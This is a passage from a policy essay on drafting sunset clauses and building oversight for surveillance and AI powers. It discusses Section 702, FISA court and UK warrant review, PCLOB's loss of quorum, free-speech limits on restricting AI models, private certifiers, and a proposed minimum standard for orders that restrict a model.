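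A badly placed expiry date can also remove protections. The June repeal covered all of Title VII, including sections that required a court order before agencies could target an American abroad. Before 2008, the attorney general's approval had been enough for much of that surveillance. The lapse of section 215 had also ended limits on collecting business records. A drafter should attach the expiry date to the power and make the limits on officials permanent.

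An administration may also replace an expired law with something less accountable. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would have no expiry date unless the president included one, and Congress would not have voted on it.

### Expiry dates in AI law

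The most prominent expiry date in American AI policy is in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from House members of both parties. The bill would set federal rules for AI and override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The override would end three years after enactment, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the bill by early December.

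Newsweek reports an end date for the override but none for the federal framework. If the final bill follows that pattern, the states would get their authority back after three years, but any federal power over developers would continue until Congress repealed it. Someone who heard that the bill had a "three-year sunset" could easily assume that the federal power would end then too. Readers can check whether the bill sets separate end dates for the federal duties, the orders that officials make under them and the information that officials collect.

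The three years run from enactment, so if an agency took two years to write its rules, developers would face neither state nor federal duties for most of the period. Congress could avoid this gap by starting the override only when equivalent federal duties take effect, and ending it immediately if those duties lapse.

A federal statute that overrides a state law usually doesn't repeal it, so California could probably enforce SB 53 again as soon as the override ended. By then the law's compute threshold might be badly out of date. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, then after three years developers could match a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations with about 5 × 10²³, or 1/216 as many. Large developers would also have grown used to a single set of rules, and they would have the money and a good reason to ask for an extension. The bill could at least require a separate vote on any extension.

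California's new bills need expiry dates more urgently than SB 53 did, because they would create stronger powers. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend the training, use or release of a model. A sunset clause for a power like that could read:

> 1. The Office's power to suspend a model expires three years after this Act takes effect.
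> 2. A suspension order lasts 30 days. A judge may extend it by up to 60 days at a time. Every order ends when the power expires.
> 3. Within 90 days after the power expires, the Office must delete the confidential information it obtained by using the power, except records that a court needs for an open case.
> 4. The Office must publish a review of every order at least six months before the power expires. If it does not, the power expires on the day the review was due.
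> 5. The legislature may renew the power only in a bill that deals with nothing else.
> 6. The limits in this Act on how officials may use information do not expire.

Paragraph 2 prevents suspension orders from outlasting the law's three years. Without it, a one-year order issued on the last day would continue into a fourth year. For each suspended model, the review would have to describe what danger officials saw, what the developer changed, and whether similar models elsewhere caused the harm that the Office had feared. If the Office never used the power, the review would have to explain why the state still needed it.

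The clause carries a risk, because a dangerous model might be under suspension when the power expires. The legislature would have six months' warning from the review, and officials could ask a court for an injunction if they had evidence of imminent harm. A federal version would also need a paragraph to stop officials from imposing the same suspension under export law.

A duty to report incidents is different because it gives officials little power over anyone, and if it lapsed, the public would lose its warning of the next break-in. The legislature could make that duty permanent and put the expiry date on its details instead, such as the spending threshold and the list of reportable incidents. The old details would stay in force until legislators agreed on new ones.

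## Setting up oversight that can refuse and correct

An expiry date brings a power back to the legislature every few years, but officials use the power in between, and somebody has to check how. That checking involves four jobs, each of which needs different powers:

| Job | What the overseer needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a measure beforehand | Power to refuse, and someone to argue against the government | The agency leaves out awkward facts |
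| Inspecting it in use | Direct access to records and systems | The agency controls its own inspector, or disputes the rules |
| Correcting errors | Power to stop the measure or delete data, and a duty to tell the person affected | The person never learns what happened |
| Reporting to the public | Freedom to publish, and a consistent way of counting | The count changes, or officials ignore the report |

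### Approving beforehand

In February 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused a government plan to use Section 702 against drug traffickers, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The judges wanted the NSA and CIA to add to their procedures the stricter test that the law applies to information about Americans. The agencies did so, and the court approved the plan in April. The refusal changed the agencies' written rules, but it is weaker evidence that analysts changed what they do.

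In 2006, the same court approved the bulk collection of phone records within a day, after hearing only from the government. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) later found the programme nearly useless. Outside lawyers must now take part in every yearly review of Section 702, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

In Britain, ministers' warrants for the most intrusive surveillance need a judge's approval. The judges work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is a senior judge himself. They have refused few warrants, which could mean that ministers send them fewer weak ones or that the judges are too trusting.

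The judges were certainly missing some facts. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it had stored intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. MI5 had known this for years, while judges approved warrants on the assurance that it handled data lawfully. Fulford then demanded stronger proof than usual before his judges approved more warrants. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from 2014 to 2019.

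Fulford could respond quickly because his office both approves warrants and inspects how agencies use them. That is a good reason to combine the two jobs, although an inspector may hesitate to expose a warrant that a colleague approved.

### Inspecting the FBI's searches

The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data have the most detailed public record. A court opinion published in 2023 described about 278,000 improper searches in 2020 and early 2021, including searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. In summer 2021, under criticism from the court and the Justice Department, the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in its searches by default. Congress added more rules in 2024. With some exceptions, a supervisor or lawyer must now approve a search for an American in advance, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702*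 (2025).

The first two figures below come from *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article, and the rest from ODNI and an official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). Each year runs from December to November.

| Year | Searches for Americans | Method of counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3.4 million | Includes repeats |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | Includes repeats |
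| 2022, recounted | 119,383 | Leaves out repeats |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Leaves out repeats |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Leaves out repeats and misses some searches |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Leaves out repeats and misses some searches |

Comparing 3.4 million with 7,413 would exaggerate the improvement. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches concerned possible victims of foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure. A change in counting to leave out repeats then lowered the 2022 figure by about two-fifths, without any change in what the FBI did. The fairest comparison is between 2022 and 2023, when the count fell by 52% under the same method.

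The last two figures are too low. According to Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the FBI had a filter that let staff search for Americans without anyone recording or counting the search. Justice Department lawyers learned of it in August 2024, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. If the filter hid at least 1,900 more searches in 2024 than in 2025, the apparent rise in 2025 was really a fall. A separate counting rule inflates the figures, because when the FBI searches for 50 people at once and one is American, it counts 50 searches for Americans.

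The improvement still seems real. The fact sheet reports that 98.9% of the searches reviewed followed the rules. In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be breaking the rules on a large scale, but had examined only one year and could not say that the problems were "entirely in the past" (ArcaMax, 2025). PCLOB's staff worry that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment now deter some useful searches. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of success. The share that break the rules is a better measure, but it can still hide a change in who the FBI searches for. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, while the total rose by only a third.

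Most of this inspection happens inside the executive branch. Every search for an American now gets one review beforehand and two afterwards, all by people who ultimately answer to the attorney general. In 2022 the inspector general found that disagreements between the FBI and the Justice Department's own lawyers over which searches were permissible had delayed reports of violations to the court, according to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022). In May 2025 news organisations reported that the FBI had closed its Office of Internal Auditing, yet the March 2026 fact sheet still lists that office as one of the two reviewers. Whoever does those reviews now, the FBI should not have the power to close the office that audits it.

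### Correcting errors

People usually cannot complain about a secret search because they don't know about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to collect their messages. The government must notify defendants when it plans to use certain foreign-intelligence surveillance against them in court, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted only six such criminal cases in 2025.

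British law goes further by requiring the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to tell people about a serious error that affected them, if disclosure is in the public interest, and to explain that they can go to a tribunal. The rule responds to cases in which mistakes in tracing internet addresses led police to arrest innocent people in child-abuse investigations. Some of those people had their children taken into care. The rule's weakness is that the commissioner decides which errors count as serious. The tribunal can order compensation or the destruction of records, though in the MI5 case it ordered neither.

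### Reporting to the public

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister, can see secret material and reports to Parliament on how the terrorism laws work, but cannot block anything. Lord Carlile, who held the post until 2011, criticised a power that let police search people without suspicion, but police still used it more than 100,000 times in the year to March 2010. About one search in 200 led to an arrest, none of them for terrorism. The government suspended the power in July 2010, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it. Police in Great Britain first used its narrower replacement in 2017.

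The next reviewer, David Anderson, had more success. In 2015 he recommended that judges approve surveillance warrants, and the following year Parliament required their approval in addition to the minister's. A reviewer who can only publish reports may therefore achieve a lot when a government is already rewriting a law, but much less when the police want to keep a power they already have.

PCLOB's record is similar. Its 2014 report on phone records came out while the public was still angry about the programme, and Congress narrowed the law the next year. Agencies still publish some figures the board asked for in 2014. But in 2023 its members split along party lines over whether a court should approve searches for Americans, and Congress renewed Section 702 without requiring court approval, according to The Record's *Trump admin tells all Democrats on intelligence oversight board to resign*.

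### How the American board lost its quorum

PCLOB is supposed to have five members from both parties. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, and too few members for a quorum. Two of the three sued.

In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the removals illegal. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. An appeals court suspended his ruling on 1 July, according to The Washington Times (2025), and later paused the case until the Supreme Court decided a similar one about the Federal Trade Commission.

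That decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, came on 29 June 2026. Congress may not stop a president from dismissing the heads of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. The removed PCLOB members can argue that their board only investigates and advises, but the law that created it does not expressly protect them from removal. The D.C. Circuit (2025) said the main question was whether Congress had restricted their removal at all. The members' case was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the court to protect the board.

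The board has kept working in a reduced form. Under Williams, its staff published the April 2026 report on Section 702, finishing a project that a full board had approved in December 2024. The report calls the programme highly valuable. Senator Ron Wyden dismissed it as the work of a board that Trump had purged, and a spokesperson replied that the rules for working without a quorum dated from October 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

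Wyden's criticism is only partly fair. The report disclosed the rise in sensitive searches, and its assessment of the FBI's compliance matches the inspector general's. But nobody was left on the board to write a dissent, as two members did in 2014, so readers can no longer tell whether a sceptic with access to the same secrets would have agreed.

### What American courts could review

A company asking a court to lift a restriction on AI would probably argue that the restriction violates free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how that argument might go. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

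Their analysis considers each part of AI development separately. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because researchers write them and discuss them with each other. It probably does not protect model weights, because they are numbers that instruct a machine. A model's output probably counts as the user's speech, but not as the model's own. The main precedent, *Bernstein v. Department of State*, concerned an encryption program that an academic wanted to publish in the 1990s. The case never produced a binding ruling, so all these predictions are uncertain.

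Two restrictions that sound similar could fare very differently:

- If the government classified AI research as secret, judges would probably treat the order as a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.
- If it required approval before a developer released a model, judges would probably allow the requirement as long as the procedure was fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must go to court promptly and prove its case.

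The distinction between weights and speech is the weakest part of the analysis. Mark and Scher acknowledge the objection that the two are hard to separate because a language model's function is to produce expression. Taking a model offline also affects people who want to read its answers, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. Users might therefore have a better claim than the developer.

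A court could also ask whether Congress had authorised the restriction. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a system for approving models would need a new statute, and worry that ordinary rule-making would be too slow for AI. They think due process would cause fewer problems, but advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company whose model is already on sale clearly has something to lose, but one still waiting for approval might not.

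Judges may defer to the government even when they can review its decision. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, largely because of the data it collected about Americans. Judges would have even less to review if officials again used export controls, as they did against Fable 5.

### Consent from the legislature

The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, has proposed requiring governments to get the legislature's consent for major uses of AI. This would address Goitein's worry that AI can expand a power without any change in the law, because officials would need a vote before using a model to read the whole Section 702 database.

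Defining a "major" use is the hard part. In 2022 San Diego required its city council to approve surveillance technology, but it narrowed the rule in 2024 after finding that it covered hundreds of tools. A legislature could avoid this problem by voting only on systems that analyse a large share of the population's records or help decide whom to detain. Its consent would still be only a first check, because legislators who approve a program cannot inspect each search, and they might give their consent as part of a bill that nobody dares to oppose.

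### Competing private overseers

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a different kind of overseer. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The government authorises several private bodies to certify AI developers, and supervises them.
2. A developer chooses one and accepts its standards. Joining is voluntary.
3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that its users cause by misusing its models.
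4. The private bodies compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and come under too much political pressure. Several certifiers could try different methods, and no single official could use them all to punish a disliked company. But a certifier that fails too many developers may lose customers to a more lenient one. The liability protection makes this worse, because a developer would get the same protection from the most lenient certifier as from the strictest. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom".

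Evidence from India suggests which safeguards matter. In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

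An AI law could easily copy the random assignment and central payment. Rechecking would be harder because AI safety, unlike pollution, has no agreed measure. Random assignment would also remove most of the competition for customers that Ball wants, although the government could still compare the bodies' results and drop the worst. Even then, a private certifier could withhold a certificate but not stop a release, and it would have no authority over a government that restricts a model.

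### A minimum standard for restricting a model

An order that delays, limits or bans an AI model should meet at least these conditions:

1. **Written reasons.** Within 24 hours, officials tell the developer what the model can do, what harm they fear and what change would end the restriction.
2. **A named legal basis.** The order cites the statute and section it relies on. If officials have no such power, they state in writing that the developer may refuse.
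3. **A quick appeal.** A judge hears both sides within three working days. The order lapses unless the judge approves it, and the judge can narrow or shorten it.
4. **A published count.** Twice a year, an overseer publishes the number of orders and informal requests, how long each lasted and how many a judge rejected. If the method of counting changes, the overseer publishes both counts for a year.
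5. **A protected overseer.** The people who inspect and count these orders do not work for the officials who issue them, and those officials cannot dismiss them at will.

Under these conditions, the government could still have taken Fable 5 offline on Friday 12 June. But a judge would have had to decide by the following Wednesday whether a reported jailbreak justified the shutdown, and other developers would have learned what Anthropic had to fix.

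The fifth condition is now difficult to meet in the United States. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire members of a new AI commission with power over companies at will, and the same may be true of an appeals board inside the executive branch. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the board that hears federal workers' appeals, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. It would be safer to give the appeal to ordinary federal judges, who serve for life, and the inspection and counting to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Britain has a simpler solution, because removing the Investigatory Powers Commissioner normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

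When a threat is too urgent to wait for a judge, officials can act first and seek approval afterwards. In an emergency, a British minister can issue a surveillance warrant immediately, and a judge must review it within three working days. If the judge refuses to approve it, the surveillance stops, and the judge can order officials to destroy what they collected. Officials will still object that court approval is too slow. In 2023 the White House called it "operationally unworkable" for searches about Americans, as the reporter Eric Tucker noted. That is a reasonable concern about a rule that always requires approval first. But emergencies may be rarer than officials suggest. The FBI can run a batch of searches without its lawyers' approval in an emergency, and in 2025 it never did.

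Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a full explanation of why a model is dangerous could teach someone to misuse it. Officials could put those details in a sealed annex for the judge and for company lawyers with security clearance. They would rarely need to hide which law they used or how long the order would last. The surveillance court's February 2025 refusal concerned one of the government's most secret programmes, and the public could read it by August. In the TikTok case, the government filed classified evidence, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favour on the public record alone.
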